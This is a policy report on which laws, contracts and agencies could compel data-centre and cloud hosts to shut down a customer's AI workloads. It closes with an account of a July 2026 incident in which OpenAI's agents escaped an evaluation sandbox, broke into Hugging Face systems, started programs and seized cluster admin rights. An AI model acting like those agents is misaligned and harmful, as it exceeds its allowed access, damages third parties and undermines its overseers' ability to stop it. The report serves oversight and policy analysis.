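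On 16 June 2026, the UK House of Commons rejected a proposed clause that would have made the government publish a strategy for dealing with foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology. The vote was 255 to 77, according to Valerie Vaz's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a summary on the MP's website. The majority may still have been worried about these risks, since British governments usually defeat amendments they didn't write.

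Heim and colleagues suggest that an American host could report on a customer in an allied country to that country's own government. Orders to stop a customer could work the same way, so that only a British authority could order an American host to cut off a British company. This would protect a company in Nayara's position, but it would involve a second government, and possibly a second set of lawyers, in the decision.

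They also recommend confidential computing, in which the chip keeps a customer's data hidden even from the host. This addresses the fear of spying but not of a shut-off, because a host can cut the power to a server whose data it can't read. Their proposed club of countries, in which only members could buy advanced chips freely, would probably increase the fear of a shut-off.

Colocation gives a wary government more protection. If a British company owns its servers and rents space from a British landlord, a foreign cloud company has no account to suspend, and only British courts can order the landlord to cut the power. The protection is weaker if the landlord is a subsidiary of an American company such as Equinix, although the staff who could cut the power would still be in Britain and subject to British law.

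### What the laws cover

Several laws and bills since 2023 bear on whether an official could make a host stop a customer. Some never took effect.

| Measure | Status | Effect on stopping a customer | Does it reach colocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule on foreign cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024; not finalised | Commerce could make cloud hosts restrict or close foreign accounts | Probably not, though it covers bare metal |
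| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Operators of very large clusters would have needed the ability to shut a customer down promptly | Probably not |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None; its duties fall on developers | No |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law on 10 September 2026 | Ministers could give regulated companies national security directions | Yes |

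#### Foreign customers of American clouds

The Commerce Department (2024) proposed that American cloud hosts check the identity of every foreign customer. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, compared this with the "know your customer" checks that other industries already make. Hosts would also have had to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models.

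The part about stopping customers is headed "special measures". Heim and colleagues explain that it would let the government make a host limit or close an account, or cut off a whole country, where foreign customers had shown a pattern of using American clouds for cyber-attacks. The government couldn't have used it against a foreign customer who was merely training a worrying model, or against any American customer. The power came from a law on national emergencies. In a letter to Congress that March, the White House (2024) described the emergency as concerning cyber-attacks "originating from, or directed by persons located" wholly or largely abroad.

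The rule took its definition of a cloud service from a 2021 executive order. The definition covers processing, storage or networks supplied to a customer who mostly doesn't control the hardware. It includes whole physical machines rented to one customer, so Hetzner's American equivalents and most neoclouds would have had to comply. Colocation customers own their hardware, so the rule would probably not have covered colocation.

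The Commerce Department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not finalised, although AGORA last collected the text in March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which was the basis for the rule's reports on AI training. The rule's identity checks rested on the 2021 order.

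#### California's shutdown duty

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, came closest to regulating the tools hosts use to halt customers' workloads. Most of the bill dealt with developers of very large models, but it would also have required operators of large enough computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train such a model, ask what they wanted it for, and keep records for the state's attorney general. Operators would also have had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources such a customer was using to train or run models.

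The bill would have covered only clusters capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, with fast connections between the machines. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at low precision, so a cluster would have needed about 50,000 of them to qualify. The example cluster reaches 2% of the threshold, so its host would have had no duties under the bill, even if a customer had run dangerous chatbots on it.

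The bill would have required hosts to be able to shut a customer down, but it did not let any official order a shutdown. The attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction. Most large hosts could have met the requirement easily. CoreWeave, for example, already has software that removes servers from a customer's cluster. Compliance would have been harder for a neocloud whose biggest customer runs the management controllers with its own software. The neocloud would have needed to keep a set of passwords to the controllers, or cut power at the breakers and argue that this counted as a prompt shutdown.

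When a tenant owns a cluster in a colocation building, the tenant probably "operates" it, not the landlord. A laboratory with its own servers in a rented building would therefore have had to be able to shut itself down, which the bill's rules for developers already required, and nobody outside the laboratory would have had that duty.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, although a small model in a sensitive setting could do as much harm. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. He didn't single out the cluster rules, but the veto ended them too. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state but places no shutdown duty on hosts.

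#### Britain's data-centre bill

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) is the only measure in the table that applies directly to colocation. It makes data centres an essential service, alongside utilities such as electricity and water. The government planned to cover data centres of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW or more if a company runs the data centre only for its own use. A colocation building containing only the example cluster, at 1.3 MW, would narrowly qualify.

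*Meeting the cyber security challenge*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, says the bill would let the Secretary of State give national security directions, and calls the new powers wide. A minister could therefore give a binding instruction to the company that controls the circuit breakers, which neither the American rule nor the Californian bill offered. A direction to cut off a program that was attacking hospitals from a Manchester data centre would be easy to defend. It would be harder to defend stopping a lawful training run, because the bill deals with threats to networks and the run wouldn't be threatening any.

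The bill's main purpose is to keep data centres running. The UK government's policy paper cites an NHS trust that spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology costs after a failure disrupted patient care, and reports that 62% of large British businesses rely on data-centre services. According to Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a regulated company would have to notify its regulator of a significant incident within 24 hours of learning about it and send a report within 72 hours. Data centres would also have to alert customers the incident might affect. Executives who must show that their data centres are reliable may hesitate to switch a customer off without a written direction.

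The House of Commons sent the bill to the House of Lords on 17 June 2026, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). The law firm Gowling WLG predicts in *Regulating data centres* that the bill will become law later in 2026. A page the firm updated on 10 September still described the bill as not yet law. The bill's provisions would start only after further regulations, and the government still has to write codes of practice.

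The European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive (NIS2) already covers colocation. Supervisors can give large data centres binding instructions to prevent or remedy a security incident, and a supervisor might stretch this power to order the disconnection of a customer whose servers were causing one. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can make the developer of a general-purpose model restrict or withdraw it, but has no matching power over the data centre housing the servers.

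### Who could order CoreWeave to stop OpenAI

Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave can act on a regulator's demand only if the regulator oversees CoreWeave. In the United States, it is hard to name an agency that could quickly issue such a demand against an American customer.

Emergency directives from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) bind federal agencies, not private companies. CISA could recommend that CoreWeave isolate the servers, but the recommendation would not be binding.

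The Bureau of Industry and Security has power over CoreWeave, which must obey export controls like any company that handles advanced chips. The bureau can act quickly, without first publishing a rule, as it did in August 2022 when it told NVIDIA by letter that it needed a licence to sell certain chips to China. But this power depends on an export or a foreign user, so the bureau would have to find a foreign connection before it could act against an American laboratory using servers in Texas. The Treasury's sanctions office has a similar limit in practice, though it could make CoreWeave cut off a sanctioned foreign customer overnight.

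The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair business practices, which might include letting a dangerous AI system attack people. It normally needs a court order to stop something immediately. In June 2009 it sued Pricewert, a hosting company that traded as 3FN, accusing it of sheltering botnets and child abuse material. A federal court in California issued a temporary restraining order before Pricewert had a chance to respond, and directed the data centres and carriers that served the company to cut it off.

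The Pricewert order applied to colocation hosts, although the government's complaint was against their customer. A similar order could name the landlord, the GPU cloud provider and the hyperscaler together, so nobody would have to find out first which of them was able to act. It would also be consistent with OpenAI's contract, which mentions injunctions.

For the hospital attack, the most practical option is therefore to ask a judge to order the host to stop, which the hospital, the Justice Department or the FTC could do. The same request would probably fail against a legal training run, because a judge can act only if the customer is breaking a law or is about to break one.

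Under the Communications Act of 1934, a president who proclaims a state or threat of war can close facilities for wire communication. Nobody has tested whether that includes a GPU data centre. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other contracts, and it shields companies from damages when they comply. A president could in theory use it to claim the GPUs that OpenAI was using, but this would be an indirect way to switch off a model and would end up in court.

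Heim and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that the US government would need new legal authority to use hosts to halt domestic training runs. They also wanted formal rules on when a developer loses access, an appeal process, and agreed channels between hosts and regulators. The channels need no new law. For example, CoreWeave and the FBI could already exchange phone numbers for night-time contact.

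### Who stopped the computing in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI stopped an attack by its own AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, using an evaluation called ExploitGym. Agents running on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol escaped their test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

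OpenAI describes the shutdown in its technical report on the incident. The order of events shows how long a well-informed company took to stop its own models.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | An internal software server that agents had broken into | OpenAI |
| By 20 July | Access through two stolen credentials | Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | The ExploitGym evaluations, six programs the agents had started, and outside network access for that research environment | OpenAI |
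| By 23 July | All work then known to use that family of research models | OpenAI |
| 25 July | All training and running of the research model and of models derived from it | OpenAI |
| 29 July | One more saved version from the same family, which was still handling a little traffic | OpenAI |

OpenAI had two earlier chances to stop its evaluations. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but it resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI stopped the evaluations eleven or twelve days after that.

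OpenAI stopped the evaluations within about a day of deciding to act. It took five more days to halt everything connected with the research model and another four to find the last version. The company owned the models and could look up which jobs were using them. A host ordered to "stop the model" would have known much less, and its only sure way to comply might have been to switch off all of OpenAI's research machines.

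OpenAI's account of the response doesn't mention any action by a company that hosted its research computing. The report does refer to a managed cloud service, so someone else ran at least part of that computing. The account is also OpenAI's own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their mandate didn't include checking who switched off what afterwards.

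Hugging Face protected itself without help from a host. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July and replaced the credentials it knew the attacker had taken. When OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July and called about them, Hugging Face had already cancelled them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned from this call that its own agents were responsible. One of OpenAI's server names had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.

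If Hugging Face had recognised that name on 16 July and complained to OpenAI's host, the host would have seen a large customer sending web requests and would presumably have forwarded the complaint to OpenAI. If the host's contract resembled CoreWeave's, it couldn't have suspended anything without an order or a request from OpenAI. The complaint might still have alerted OpenAI three days before its own monitoring did on 19 July.

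The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud for running code, and stored files in an account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI worked to preserve and then remove the files at the unnamed company, and it doesn't mention a suspension by either host. Each host could presumably have closed the account involved within minutes if someone had alerted it.

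The July shutdown worked because OpenAI's staff could still access their own systems. On 19 July agents gained administrator rights over the cluster that OpenAI's cloud service managed, and OpenAI had to rebuild it. If the agents had used those rights to lock the engineers out, OpenAI would have had to ask the cloud company to stop the cluster. Even a contract like CoreWeave's allows the company to do that without involving a judge or regulator.
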